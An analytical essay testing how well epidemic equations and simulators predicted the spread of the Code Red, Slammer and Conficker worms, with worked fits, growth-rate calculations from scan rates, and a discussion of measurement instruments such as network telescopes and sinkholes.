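# How well epidemic models predicted the Code Red, Slammer and Conficker worms

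## The three worms, the epidemic models and what counts as a prediction

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other computers over a network without a user's help. Each infected machine looks for more machines to infect, so infections can grow the way cases of a contagious disease do. Epidemiologists already had equations for that kind of growth, and Kephart, White and Chess at IBM applied them to computer viruses between 1991 and 1993 (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002, *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*). Those viruses spread mostly on shared disks, within small circles of users. Worms that attack machines directly across the Internet are closer to the textbook case, in which anyone can infect anyone. Three of these worms, Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Conficker (2008), left enough data to test the equations.

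### The outbreaks

Code Red attacked Microsoft's IIS web server software through a flaw that the security firm eEye made public on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft patched eight days later. An early version appeared on 12 July, but all its copies worked through the same lists of addresses and it spread slowly. The version that caused the epidemic began to spread on 19 July. Each infected machine picked Internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever it found there. One such attempt is a scan, and Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, observed roughly 11 scans a second per machine. They counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours. (CodeRedII, which followed on 4 August, used the same flaw but was an unrelated program.)

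Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software and the smaller desktop version, MSDE 2000. It too scanned at random, but the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply from the target, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Most infections happened within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first half hour, a figure it treats as a lower bound.

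Conficker began to spread quickly on 21 November 2008, according to *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, by CAIDA (the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis in San Diego, whose researchers also worked on the Code Red and Slammer counts). The worm attacked a flaw in the Server service of Windows, which Microsoft had patched on 23 October. The original, Conficker A, spread only by scanning. Conficker B, which appeared at the end of December, also copied itself to shared network folders, trying more than 240 common passwords, and to USB drives. *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) put the active population in early February 2009 at under 1 million addresses for A and under 3 million for B. Conficker lasted long enough for *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) to study its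 cleanup six years later.

### The SI model and the logistic curve

The simplest epidemic model, SI, divides machines into susceptible and infected, and an infected machine stays infected. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derives it for Code Red in a few lines.

Let N be the vulnerable population, meaning the number of reachable machines that the worm could infect. Let a be the share of them that carries the worm at time t, so that N a machines are infected. Let K, the initial compromise rate, be the number of new infections that one infected machine causes per hour at the very start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. As the worm spreads, more and more of its successful hits land on machines that already have it, and those hits achieve nothing. Once a share a is infected, each copy causes only K(1 − a) new infections per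 hour. In a short interval dt, all the infected machines together therefore add

N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

and dividing both sides by N dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

The factor a makes growth accelerate, since more infected machines do more scanning. The factor (1 − a) slows it as targets run out. The solution is the logistic curve, which has the shape of an S:

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))).

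T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before T, the denominator is close to 1, so a grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. Well after T, a approaches 1 and nearly every vulnerable machine has the worm, a state called saturation. The SI model therefore predicts full infection in the long run. A worm that starts on one machine takes about ln N / K to reach the halfway point. For 360,000 vulnerable machines and the K of 1.8 per hour that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red, that is about seven hours.

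Published doubling times do not always follow this formula. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) equates a K of 7 per minute for Slammer with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, and gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. Both times match 1/K if K for Code Red is 1.6 per hour, the value in the study by Moore and colleagues. But the infected population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of 1/K, because each infected machine finds one victim in that time and the new victims start scanning straight away. With ln 2 / K, the doubling times would be 5.9 seconds and 26 minutes. So either the values of K or the doubling times are too high by more than 40%, and anyone comparing a calculated rate with a published one has to know which of the two the researchers measured.

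Staniford and colleagues called their version the random constant spread model and listed its simplifications. They took N as fixed, which ignores patching during the outbreak and machines that people switch off at night. They gave every infected machine the same K, whatever its processor or connection, and conceded that this was "only an approximation". They also assumed that the worm picked its targets perfectly at random, and they ignored any spread behind firewalls.

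They also remarked that the speed of the takeover depends only on K and "not at all on the number of machines". This is true of the equation once K is given, but K itself depends on the number of machines. The Internet addresses in use then were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32 of them, about 4.3 billion, and a random scan hit a vulnerable machine with probability N / 2^32. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines, N, therefore doubles K.

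### Adding removal: SIR and SIS

Owners clean, patch or disconnect infected machines. The removal rate, γ, is the share of infected machines that leave the infected state per unit of time. The prediction now depends on what happens to a machine afterwards.

If cleaned machines become immune, the result is the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), which epidemiologists also know by the names of Kermack and McKendrick. With s, i and r for the three shares of the population,

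ds/dt = −K s i

di/dt = K s i − γ i

dr/dt = γ i.

According to the middle equation, infection increases only while K s is greater than γ, that is, while the susceptible share exceeds γ/K. At the start s is close to 1, so a worm takes off only if K is greater than γ. The ratio K/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0. An infected machine stays infected for 1/γ on average and causes K new infections per unit of time while targets are plentiful, so R0 is the number of machines it infects before somebody removes it. Above 1 there is an epidemic; below 1 the worm dies out with little spread. (Zou and colleagues print the equation for new infections with the number of machines ever infected where the standard form has the number infected now. The threshold they state belongs to the standard form, so this is presumably a slip.)

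Every SIR epidemic dies out, generally before the worm has reached every machine. The infected share rises until the susceptible share has dropped to 1/R0, then falls to zero. Dividing the equation for s by the equation for r gives ds/dr = −R0 s, which implies that the share z of machines ever infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 z) if only a handful are infected at the start. For R0 = 2, z is about 80 percent, so about a fifth of the machines are never infected even though nobody protected them.

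If cleaned machines can catch the worm again, the model is SIS:

di/dt = K i (1 − i) − γ i.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives two steady levels, i = 0 and i = 1 − γ/K. When K exceeds γ, the infection settles at 1 − γ/K, an endemic equilibrium in which new infections balance removals. Otherwise it dies out. With R0 = 2, half the machines are infected at equilibrium, although which machines are infected changes over time.

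The choice between SIS and SIR depends on how people remove the worm. Zou and colleagues rejected SIS for studying a single worm because they thought a patched or cleaned machine would probably be immune. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, also thought SIR was often the better approximation where a patch exists. This is only partly true of Code Red, which resided only in memory. CAIDA points out that a reboot removed the worm but left the machine open to reinfection. On 19 July the worm scanned so heavily that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. The same outbreak therefore included rebooted machines that behaved as in SIS and patched machines that behaved as in SIR. Neither model accounts for patches on machines that were never infected, which is one of the gaps Zou and colleagues meant to close with their two-factor model.

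### What the instruments count

Nobody can inspect every machine on the Internet during an outbreak, so researchers estimate the number of infected machines from traffic that reaches networks they monitor.

A network telescope is a block of unused Internet addresses. Legitimate traffic has no reason to go there, so much of what arrives comes from worms and other scanners. The telescope described in CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* covered one address in 256 and so received about one in 256 random scans. Larger telescopes detect infected machines sooner. If a telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses and an infected machine sends r scans a second, the average wait for the machine's first scan to arrive is 1/(r p) seconds. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) calculates this wait for 10 scans a second, about Code Red's pace. The average is 25.6 seconds for a telescope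 covering one address in 256, 1.82 hours for a block of 65,536 addresses, the size of many university networks, and more than 13 years for a single address.

Logs from firewalls and intrusion detectors on ordinary networks can substitute for a network telescope when the worm's traffic is easy to distinguish from other traffic. Slammer's traffic met this condition, and Moore and colleagues used logs from DShield, a project that pools them from many networks.

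A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that receives the connections infected machines try to make to their controllers. Every few hours, Conficker A computed a list of 250 web domain names from the current date and tried to contact them, in case its makers had registered one and left new instructions there. Porras and colleagues disassembled the program, computed the names months ahead, registered some of them and logged the machines that contacted them. Because the two variants sent different requests, the logs also separated A from B. A sinkhole can record infected machines whether or not their scans reach a telescope, but it misses machines whose connections are blocked by a firewall.

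These instruments yield scan counts and lists of distinct addresses. The epidemic equations are about infected machines, which is a third quantity.

Scan counts follow the number of infected machines as long as each machine scans at a steady rate. Staniford and colleagues fitted their curve to scans per hour at one site because every copy of Code Red had the same chance of hitting that site in any given hour. A newly infected machine might take hours to reach that network, so the number of distinct addresses seen there lagged behind the true epidemic. But when a worm congests the network, scans per machine drop, and the scan count can level off while infections continue.

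Counting distinct addresses can overstate or understate the number of infected machines. Many providers give a customer a new address at each connection, so one machine can be counted several times, while a household or office router can hide several machines behind one address. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. They concluded that address counts are not an accurate measure over periods longer than 24 hours. The July figure of 359,000 comes from a single day, so it is much less prone to this error.

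Faults in a worm's code can also distort the counts. Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to part of the address space, so many copies could never reach a given telescope. The scans from all copies together still covered the Internet evenly, so the researchers could estimate the total scanning rate well, but they could only put a lower bound on the number of infected machines. Conficker's scans reached just a quarter of all addresses, probably because of a similar bug.

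CAIDA compared two instruments' records of Conficker for 25 January 2009 and found that they differed widely. A sinkhole had logged 1.51 million addresses, and a telescope had recorded 1.27 million addresses scanning the port that Conficker attacks, but only 580,722 addresses were on both lists. Some of the mismatch came from scanners unrelated to Conficker, and some from filtering and web proxies. CAIDA also thought that the number of infected machines missing from both lists could be significant. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives about 3.3 million addresses here. However, the method requires clean and independent samples, and these were neither, so I would not rely on the figure. A model that matched either list to within ten percent would still leave the number of infected machines uncertain by a factor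 of two or more.

### Fits and forecasts

People say a model "predicted" an outbreak whether researchers set its parameters before the data arrived, which is a forecast, or after seeing the data, which is a fit. Much of the praise for worm models is based on fits.

Fitting a finished curve is the easiest test. The logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, K and T, and a third when the data are scans at one site, because the height of the curve is then free too. Staniford and colleagues set K to 1.8 and T to 11.9 and scaled the top to 510,000 scans an hour. Plenty of processes that start small and run into a ceiling look like an S, so a good match rules out little. The SIS model is a case in point. Its equation can take the form

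di/dt = (K − γ) i (1 − i/i*), with i* = 1 − γ/K,

which is another logistic curve with slower growth and a lower ceiling. Suppose K is 1.8 per hour and nobody removes anything. The infected count then follows exactly the same shape as with K at 2.4 and a removal rate of 0.6. On the plateau every vulnerable machine is infected in the one case and three quarters of them in the other, and no fit with a free height can tell which. Something like this happened with Code Red: from the data for 19 July, Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had come close to saturation, while Zou and colleagues, with removal and a falling infection rate in their model, concluded that it had reached only about 60 percent of susceptible machines by 19:00 UTC.

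It is harder to explain a feature of an outbreak that was not used to fit the model. Staniford (2001) posted *Code-Red*, a "tentative quantitative theory", to a security mailing list within hours of the outbreak, describing it as hasty late-night mathematics. The known version of the worm could grow only linearly because it used fixed lists of targets, while exponential growth required copies that scanned at random. The model supported the suspicion that someone had released a new version, and disassembly of the code later confirmed that suspicion.

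Another inference of this kind was less accurate. When Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, the fitted K was 0.7. Since the program had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the vulnerable population had shrunk by a little over 60 percent since July. Moore and colleagues, who had been probing a random sample of the July victims every day, found that only about 32 percent had been patched when the worm returned. Filtering and disconnection might account for part of the gap, but the survey does not support the full drop that the model implies.

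Harder again is to calculate the rate from independent inputs, without using the epidemic curve at all. For a worm that scans at random,

K = (scans per machine per hour) × N / 2^32.

The scan rate can come from the worm's code or from a machine infected in a laboratory, and N from a survey of what software people run. Serazzi and Zanero note that modellers could derive such parameters from the details of the infection mechanism but more likely infer them by fitting. The test of a model is stricter when its inputs are independent of the outbreak, which N is not if it comes from the final count of victims.

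A forecast has to give numbers before the worm appears, or at least before the part of the curve it predicts. It also has to account for events outside the equations. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to, and Zou and colleagues admit that a modeller can foresee such a stop only by reading the code. Many forecasts are conditional, estimating how many minutes a worm with a given scan rate and number of targets would take to spread. One can score them only if such a worm appears.

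What the model is supposed to predict also matters. The early growth rate depends only on K − γ and is the easiest to predict. The number of infected machines is harder because errors in the rate compound. The two published fits to Code Red's first day, 1.8 and 1.6 per hour, give numbers that differ by a factor of 2.7 after five hours of exponential growth from the same start.

Predicting the peak also requires N and a starting time. In the SI model, the peak can only mean the peak of new infections, at time T, since the number of infected machines never goes down. Final size is hardly a prediction in this model, because it always equals N, which the modeller supplies. In the SIR model, final size is a real prediction that depends on R0 and therefore on the removal rate.

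How long an outbreak lasts depends most on the removal rate, which reflects how fast people patch and clean their machines and can't be worked out from the worm's code. The rate also changes over time. In the last week of July 2001, the patched share of Code Red's victims rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage. The share doubled, from 32 to 64 percent, only once the worm was spreading again in August.

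## Growth rates calculated from worm code and tested in simulation

The formula K = scan rate × N / 2^32 gives a worm's growth rate without any curve fitting. For Code Red and Slammer, the result is fairly close to the observed rate, but only if N is the number of machines the worm eventually infected.

### Code Red

According to Staniford and colleagues, Code Red ran 99 scanning threads on each infected machine. A thread picked an address, asked for a connection, and waited for a reply or a timeout before it tried the next one. Most addresses never replied. Windows 2000, on its default settings, sends three connection requests, waits 3, 6 and 12 seconds for an answer, and gives up after 21 seconds in all. If every attempt timed out, the 99 threads would make 99/21, or about 4.7, attempts a second, which is roughly 17,000 an hour. With 359,000 vulnerable machines,

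K = 17,000 × 359,000 / 2^32 ≈ 1.4 per hour.

The fit to the July curve gave a growth rate of 1.8, which would require 6.0 attempts a second, or an average of 16.6 seconds per attempt instead of 21. For that to happen, about a fifth of the attempts would have to end almost at once, for instance because a machine at the address refused the connection. This seems plausible, but it depends on how the rest of the Internet responded in July 2001, which nobody can work out from the code.

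The scan rate measured during the outbreak is inconclusive. Moore, Shannon and Brown's figure of roughly 11 scans a second gives a K of 3.3, nearly twice the fitted value. If they were counting packets, each unanswered attempt would account for three, so the rate would be nearer 3.7 attempts a second and K about 1.1, which is below the fitted value.

Later modellers chose quite different inputs for Code Red. In *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006) use 358 scans a minute and 360,000 machines. These give a K of 1.80, so the scan rate was presumably derived from the fitted curve and can't be used to check it. In *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms*, Chen, Gao and Kwiat assume 2 scans a second and 500,000 machines. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, Rohloff and Başar use 10,188 scans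 an hour and 350,000 machines. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

| Inputs for Code Red | Scans per second | N | K per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 threads, every attempt times out | 4.7 | 359,000 | 1.4 | 29 min |
| Measured rate, counted as attempts | 11 | 359,000 | 3.3 | 13 min |
| Zou and colleagues | 6.0 | 360,000 | 1.8 | 23 min |
| Chen and colleagues | 2.0 | 500,000 | 0.84 | 50 min |
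| Rohloff and Başar | 2.8 | 350,000 | 0.83 | 50 min |

The growth rates in the slowest and fastest rows differ by a factor of four, though all the rows describe the same worm on the same day. Chen and colleagues compare their simulated curve with the measured one, and both are S-shaped. But with their inputs, including a small removal rate, a worm that starts on one machine would take about 17 hours to reach half its eventual level, while the real worm infected 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

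### Slammer

Slammer did not wait for replies, so its speed depended mostly on the network connection of the machine it had infected. A 100-megabit connection can carry about 30,000 of its 404-byte packets a second. If all 75,000 victims had scanned at that rate, the worm would have doubled every 1.3 seconds. Moore and colleagues observed at most 26,000 scans a second from a single machine, and estimated an average of about 4,000 during the early growth. With that average,

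K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.070 per second,

or 4.2 per minute, and the worm doubles every 9.9 seconds. The published doubling time is 8.5 seconds, plus or minus 1.

The calculated doubling time is just outside the published range, but the inputs are uncertain enough to explain the difference. The count of 74,856 addresses was only a lower bound on the number of vulnerable machines, and about 88,000 would bring the doubling time down to 8.5 seconds. (Zou and colleagues assume 100,000, which gives 7.4 seconds.) The average scan rate is also an estimate, because the researchers could not count infected machines directly in the first minutes.

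I would call this a consistency check rather than a prediction from code. Someone with only the program could have worked out the packet size and the maximum of 30,000 packets a second, but not the average connection speed of machines running SQL Server. Using the maximum alone gives a rate more than six times too high.

### Checking the published doubling times

Slammer's published K of 7 per minute doesn't match its published doubling time, which corresponds to a K of 4.9. At 4,000 scans a second, a K of 7 would require 125,000 vulnerable machines, two thirds more than the number of addresses seen. The calculated K of 4.2 is much closer to 4.9, so the doubling time is probably more reliable than the published K.

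For Code Red, a K of 1.8 per hour means doubling in 23 minutes, but Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes. That would require a K of 1.1, well below both fits to the July data. The weaker August outbreak doesn't explain the figure either, because its fitted K of 0.7 means doubling in 59 minutes. Moore and colleagues derive neither conversion, but most likely somebody used 1/K instead of ln 2 / K. Unlike for Slammer, scan rates can't settle which doubling time is right for Code Red, because the inputs in the table allow anything from 13 to 50 minutes.

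### The number of vulnerable machines

N is the weak point in all of these calculations. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they set N to 360,000 because Code Red infected about that many machines, although millions of Windows web servers were online that day. Before the outbreak, a modeller would have had to start from the larger number.

Staniford and colleagues cite a count of 12.6 million web servers by the survey company Netcraft, and estimate that a new flaw in IIS would make about 26 percent of them, or roughly 3 million, vulnerable. From these figures, at 4.7 scans a second, K would be about 12 per hour, and the number of infected servers would double every three and a half minutes. If there were 6 million IIS servers, K would be about 24 per hour.

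An error of this size makes a forecast badly wrong within an hour. With the same equation and scan rate, one infected machine becomes well over 100,000 in that time if K is 12, but four if K is 1.4.

The server count was too high because not every machine running IIS was vulnerable. Some administrators had installed the patch, which had been out for more than three weeks when the worm took off, and others had switched off the faulty component or kept the server behind a firewall. To estimate N in advance, someone would have had to probe a random sample of servers for the flaw. That is feasible, and Moore, Shannon and Brown did something similar once they had a list of infected machines from the July outbreak.

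Their survey allows one rough test with a separately measured N. If the only change in August had been that 32 percent of July's victims had patched, K would have fallen to about 1.2. The fitted value was 0.7, so the estimate is about 75 percent too high. That is poor, but far better than the eightfold error from counting web servers.

### Simulators compared with the equation

Researchers also tested the equation against simulated worms. A simulator tracks individual machines, generates random addresses for each infected one to target, and records which attempts reach a vulnerable machine. The results can show whether the smooth logistic curve accurately summarizes these separate events.

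Staniford and colleagues wrote a simulator with 2^32 addresses, in which every machine could reach every other. A cipher scattered the vulnerable machines across the address space and supplied the random numbers. For a worm making 10 scans a second among 300,000 vulnerable machines, the output closely matched a logistic curve with a fitted K of 2.6 per hour and a fitted midpoint, T, of 5.52 hours. The formula gives a K of 2.51 per hour, within 4 percent of the fitted value.

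Chen and colleagues questioned a different feature of the equation, its treatment of time. In the SI model a machine begins to infect others the instant it is hit. Their Analytical Active Worm Propagation model (AAWP) instead moves in steps, or ticks, each as long as one infection takes, and a new victim starts scanning only at the next tick. If n_i machines are infected at tick i and each makes r scans per tick, then

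n_(i+1) = (1 − d − p) n_i + [(1 − p)^i N − n_i] × [1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^(r n_i)].

In each tick, owners clean a share d of infected machines without patching them, and patch a share p of all vulnerable machines, infected or not. The second-to-last bracket is the number of machines that are still vulnerable and uninfected. The last bracket is the probability that at least one of the tick's r n_i scans hits a given address, so two scans that hit the same machine in one tick count as a single infection.

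They compared AAWP with a simulator by Nicholas Weaver, one of Staniford's co-authors, for a fast worm that could infect 1,000,000 vulnerable machines. It started on 10,000 of them, each infected machine made 100 scans a second, and each infection took 30 seconds. AAWP and the simulator both needed about 6 minutes to infect 90 percent of the machines, while the continuous equation needed about 5. The continuous equation is faster because it lets new victims start scanning without a delay, so the number of infected machines roughly doubles in 30 seconds. In AAWP, new victims have to wait for the next 30-second tick, and the number grows by only 70 percent.

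With removal, the difference can be much larger. In another of their examples, an infected machine causes 5 infections per tick while targets are plentiful, and owners clean every infected machine after one tick. The continuous equation settles at 80 percent of machines infected, and AAWP at 47.5 percent.

But neither example resembles Code Red or Slammer. Chen and colleagues put Code Red's infection time at one second, and by every estimate above the worm took at least 13 minutes to double. A delay that short changes the growth rate by less than a tenth of a percent. Slammer infected a machine with a single packet. For these two worms, AAWP without removal is nearly identical to the logistic curve, so its agreement with a simulator is evidence for both models.

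Zou and colleagues also dropped the assumption that all infected machines scan equally fast. They drew each machine's scan rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 358 scans a minute and a standard deviation of 100, started with 10 infected machines, and ran each simulation 100 times. They also varied where the vulnerable machines were. Their location doesn't affect how fast a worm spreads if it picks every address at random, but it can if the worm works through addresses in order, as Blaster did in 2003. When they spread the vulnerable machines evenly over all 2^32 addresses, worms that scanned in order from random starting points spread exactly as fast on average as worms that scanned at random. When they confined the machines to the part of the address space then in use, in-order scanning was slightly slower, and the runs varied considerably. The simple equation is therefore safer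 to use for Code Red and Slammer than for worms that scan in a pattern.

### How chance moves the curve

A differential equation gives the same curve every time, so it cannot show how outbreaks would differ between releases of the same worm. *The Impact of Stochastic Variance on Worm Propagation and Detection* (Nicol, 2006) attributes most of the variation in infection times to the waits between infections early in the outbreak.

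Rohloff and Başar work this out with a model in which infections happen one at a time. When i machines are infected, the wait for the next infection is random and averages

1 / (K i (1 − i/N)).

For Code Red, with a K of 1.8 per hour, the first infected machine takes 33 minutes on average to find a victim. With 100 infected machines the average wait is 20 seconds, and with half the vulnerable population infected it is about a fiftieth of a second. Each wait follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the first wait could easily be five minutes or an hour and a half. Random variations in the later waits of a few seconds largely cancel out.

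Because the waits are independent, their variances add up. From one infected machine to half the vulnerable population, the total is close to

(1/K²) (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π² / (6K²),

and its square root, the standard deviation of the time to the halfway point, is about 1.28/K. The first wait accounts for 61 percent of the variance and the first ten together for 94 percent. For Code Red the standard deviation comes to 43 minutes, on a journey of about seven hours. For Slammer, with the K of 4.9 per minute that its doubling time implies, it is 16 seconds.

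Chance therefore mostly shifts the whole curve earlier or later and hardly changes its shape. If the first machine takes an extra hour to find a victim, every later infection comes an hour late. Rohloff and Başar simulated five Code Red outbreaks from a single infected machine, and the curves looked the same except that they were shifted in time, in some cases by hours. When they started with half the vulnerable machines already infected, the runs were effectively identical, and the largest variance over 100 runs was several orders of magnitude lower than when they started with one. The time shifts they found are about twice as long as they would be at the fitted K, because their inputs give a K of only 0.83.

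The smooth equation also predicts infections slightly too early on average. It counts fractions of an infected machine, so growth starts before the worm has infected its first victim. The mean delay relative to the equation is about 0.58/K, or 19 minutes for Code Red at a K of 1.8 per hour. Rohloff and Başar found a difference of more than half an hour with their slower worm.

Staniford and colleagues report a midpoint of 5.52 hours for their simulated worm. If it started on one machine, the equation with a K of 2.6 would put the midpoint at 4.85 hours, 40 minutes earlier. Chance may account for the difference, since the expected delay at that K is 13 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and a 40-minute delay is therefore not unusual.

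Starting with more infected machines removes most of the variation. With ten, as in the runs by Zou and colleagues, the standard deviation for a worm with Code Red's K falls from 43 minutes to 11. With 10,000, it is about 20 seconds. *Efficient Simulation of Internet Worms* uses this pattern to shorten the computation, combining separate random events with continuous equations while keeping the error in the variance within a set limit.

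Small monitoring networks rarely detect a worm during the erratic phase. In Rohloff and Başar's model, a network monitoring 15 unused addresses should receive its first Code Red scan when about 6 percent of the vulnerable machines, some 22,000, are already infected and the curve has become regular. A telescope covering one address in 256 should receive a scan after the worm's first few hundred attempts, when the worm has probably not yet found a second machine to infect.

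When researchers fit a curve to a finished outbreak, they choose T freely, so the fitted T includes the shift. A forecast counted from the moment of release would have to allow for the shift, though for Code Red an uncertainty of 43 minutes is minor compared with the possible error in N. Chance can't explain a wrong growth rate either, because once a few hundred machines are infected, random variation is far too small to raise K from 0.84 to 1.8.

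Removal makes chance matter more, because a worm can die out before it is established. In the simplest version of the SIR model, a worm that starts on one machine with an R0 of 2 dies out early in half of releases. Code Red's removal rate on its first day was probably far too low for this to matter.

### Assumptions that simulators share with the equation

The agreement between simulators and equations shows that the mathematics is right and that treating machines as a continuous quantity introduces little error. It doesn't show that the Internet behaves like either. Like the equation, the simulator of Staniford and colleagues let every machine reach every other, and for this comparison it also used a fixed N and a constant scan rate. If firewalls had blocked half of Code Red's scans, both would have been wrong by the same amount and would still have matched. Chen and colleagues also altered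 Weaver's simulator so that all new victims became active together at the next tick, as they do in AAWP, which made agreement between the two almost certain.

Zou and colleagues left human countermeasures and network congestion out of most of their models to isolate the effect of the scanning method. They accept that the real Slammer followed their curve only at first, before its own traffic slowed it.

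Zou and colleagues also tested a model against real traffic from the Witty worm of March 2004, which overwrote random parts of its victims' hard disks until the machines crashed. They used the SIR equation, counting crashes as removals, and chose a scan rate of 1,200 a second and an average survival of 11.1 hours to match the data. The model followed the first 24 hours well, but over the next few days Witty died out more slowly than it predicted. They think the main reason was that machines with fast connections and small disks crashed first, leaving the ones that lasted longer, while the equation used the same hourly crash risk for every machine. They could not rule out contributions from newly connected victims or from machines counted twice because their addresses changed. A simulator with one crash rate for all machines would have reproduced the equation's curve, along with its error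 after the first day.

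## Curves fitted to Code Red's first day

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July 2001. Less than eight hours later, Stuart Staniford, president of the security firm Silicon Defense, had fitted a curve to its spread. His post used hourly counts from Ken Eichman, a security engineer at the Chemical Abstracts Service, who logged the stray web page requests that reached his network's 65,536 addresses.

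Staniford fitted the curve by eye, but anyone can repeat the fit with a calculator. If the infected share a follows the logistic curve, then

ln(a / (1 − a)) = K (t − T),

so the left-hand side, called the log-odds, rises along a straight line with slope K. Before the surge Eichman's network was already receiving about 13,500 scans an hour, mostly from the earlier version of the worm. Subtracting these and dividing by Staniford's ceiling of 510,000 gives an estimate of a for each hour.

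| Hour starting (EDT) | Scans | Minus background | Share a | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 16,819 | 3,319 | 0.007 | −5.03 |
| 10:00 | 36,589 | 23,089 | 0.045 | −3.05 |
| 11:00 | 116,083 | 102,583 | 0.201 | −1.38 |
| 12:00 | 295,348 | 281,848 | 0.553 | 0.21 |
| 13:00 | 466,542 | 453,042 | 0.888 | 2.07 |

The log-odds rise by 7.10 in the four hours from the first row to the last, which gives a K of 1.78 per hour. A least-squares line through all five points gives 1.75 and crosses zero at 11.8. Staniford's values were 1.8 and 11.9. Each count covers a full hour, so the halfway point was at about 12:20 EDT, or 16:20 UTC. Moore and colleagues drew a logistic curve through their telescope data with a K of 1.6 and a midpoint of 16:00 UTC.

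The second digit of K is uncertain. The log-odds of a logistic curve would rise by the same amount each hour, but here they rise by 1.98, 1.67, 1.59 and 1.86. The first increase depends heavily on the background and the last on the ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 550,000 lowers K to 1.65. Staniford gave a range of 1.6 to 1.8 two weeks later, in *Re: CodeRed Activity* (2001).

Background requests are less of a problem in the counts from another network of the same size, which Goldsmith (2001) posted in *Possible CodeRed Connection Attempts*. That network normally received only about 100 such requests an hour. The same calculation, with a ceiling of 550,000, gives a K of 1.81. Staniford (2001), in *Re: CodeRed: the next generation*, reported that data from three sites all gave a K of about 1.8. This agreement shows that one network's counts are a good sample of the whole outbreak. It is weak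 evidence for the model, because all three sites were sampling the same outbreak and would have agreed whatever the shape of its curve.

The peak rate of new infections is a slightly better check. In the SI model, this rate peaks at KN/4, when half the machines are infected. With a K of 1.6 per hour and 360,000 machines, that is 2,400 new infections a minute. Moore and colleagues saw the rate reach just over 2,000 a minute before they lost their main instrument at 16:30 UTC, close to the expected peak.

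### The inference that someone had released a new version

Staniford argued that a new version of the worm caused the surge, partly because the old version could only grow linearly. The old version used fixed lists of addresses, so later copies followed the first one and found only machines that it had already infected. All copies together therefore caused K(1 − a) new infections an hour, whereas a worm with proper random numbers causes that many per infected machine. Staniford thought it "obviously hopeless" to fit a straight line to the surge.

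The logistic fit also indicates that the worm could not have been circulating since 13 July. With a K of 1.8, the number of infected machines grows sixfold every hour. If 360,000 machines were vulnerable, counting back from the midpoint gives a single infected machine at about 09:15 UTC that morning. Moore and colleagues noticed infected machines starting to probe new addresses at about 10:00 UTC, which is close, given that chance alone can shift the start by about 43 minutes.

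Reed (2001), in *Re: Re(2): 'Code Red' does not seem to be scanning for IIS*, disagreed, and thought the surge was just the "knee" of an ordinary exponential curve, followed by saturation, which required no modification to the worm. Any randomly scanning worm, old or new, would be expected to produce an S-shaped curve for 19 July. But an exponential curve has no knee, since the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. A worm that grows sixfold an hour also cannot have been at a standstill the day before.

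Eichman (2001), replying in the same thread, reported that between 3,000 and 3,700 new addresses a day had attacked his network from 16 to 18 July. The number of scans had levelled off at around 300,000 a day, then reached 4.1 million on 19 July. In *Code Red worm address generator pattern* (2001) he gave more direct evidence of a change. Until nine in the morning on the 19th, the scans had targeted 500 or 600 of his 65,536 addresses in any hour, but by mid-afternoon they were hitting about 60,900.

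Maiffret (2001), in *CodeRed: the next generation*, published a disassembly 11 hours after Staniford's post and said Staniford's analysis had prompted the search. The old version computed a number from the system clock but didn't use it. In the new version, one changed byte made the worm use that number to compute the next address, so copies no longer followed the same lists. Twelve other changed bytes stopped the worm from defacing web pages.

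This was a success for the model because it led to a claim about the program that other people could check by reading the code. Matching the curve alone would not have been enough, because Reed could match it too.

Staniford's theory of the old version predicted its growth rate less well. If the leading copy found 1.8 victims an hour, the total should have risen by about 43 a day, but Eichman was seeing about 70 times as many new addresses. Machines that changed address inflated his count, but they could hardly account for a factor of 70. Staniford was right about the shape of the old worm's growth, but something else must have made it so much faster.

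### The decline before midnight

When Staniford used Eichman's table, it ended with the hour beginning at 16:00 EDT (20:00 UTC), and the counts seemed to have leveled off. The full day's figures, in Eichman (2001), *Re: Possible CodeRed Connection Attempts*, show that scans peaked at 520,973 in the hour from 18:00 UTC and stayed near 514,000 for the next two hours. They then fell to 500,000, 481,000 and finally 450,000 in the last hour before midnight. After subtracting the background, the drop from the peak is 14 percent.

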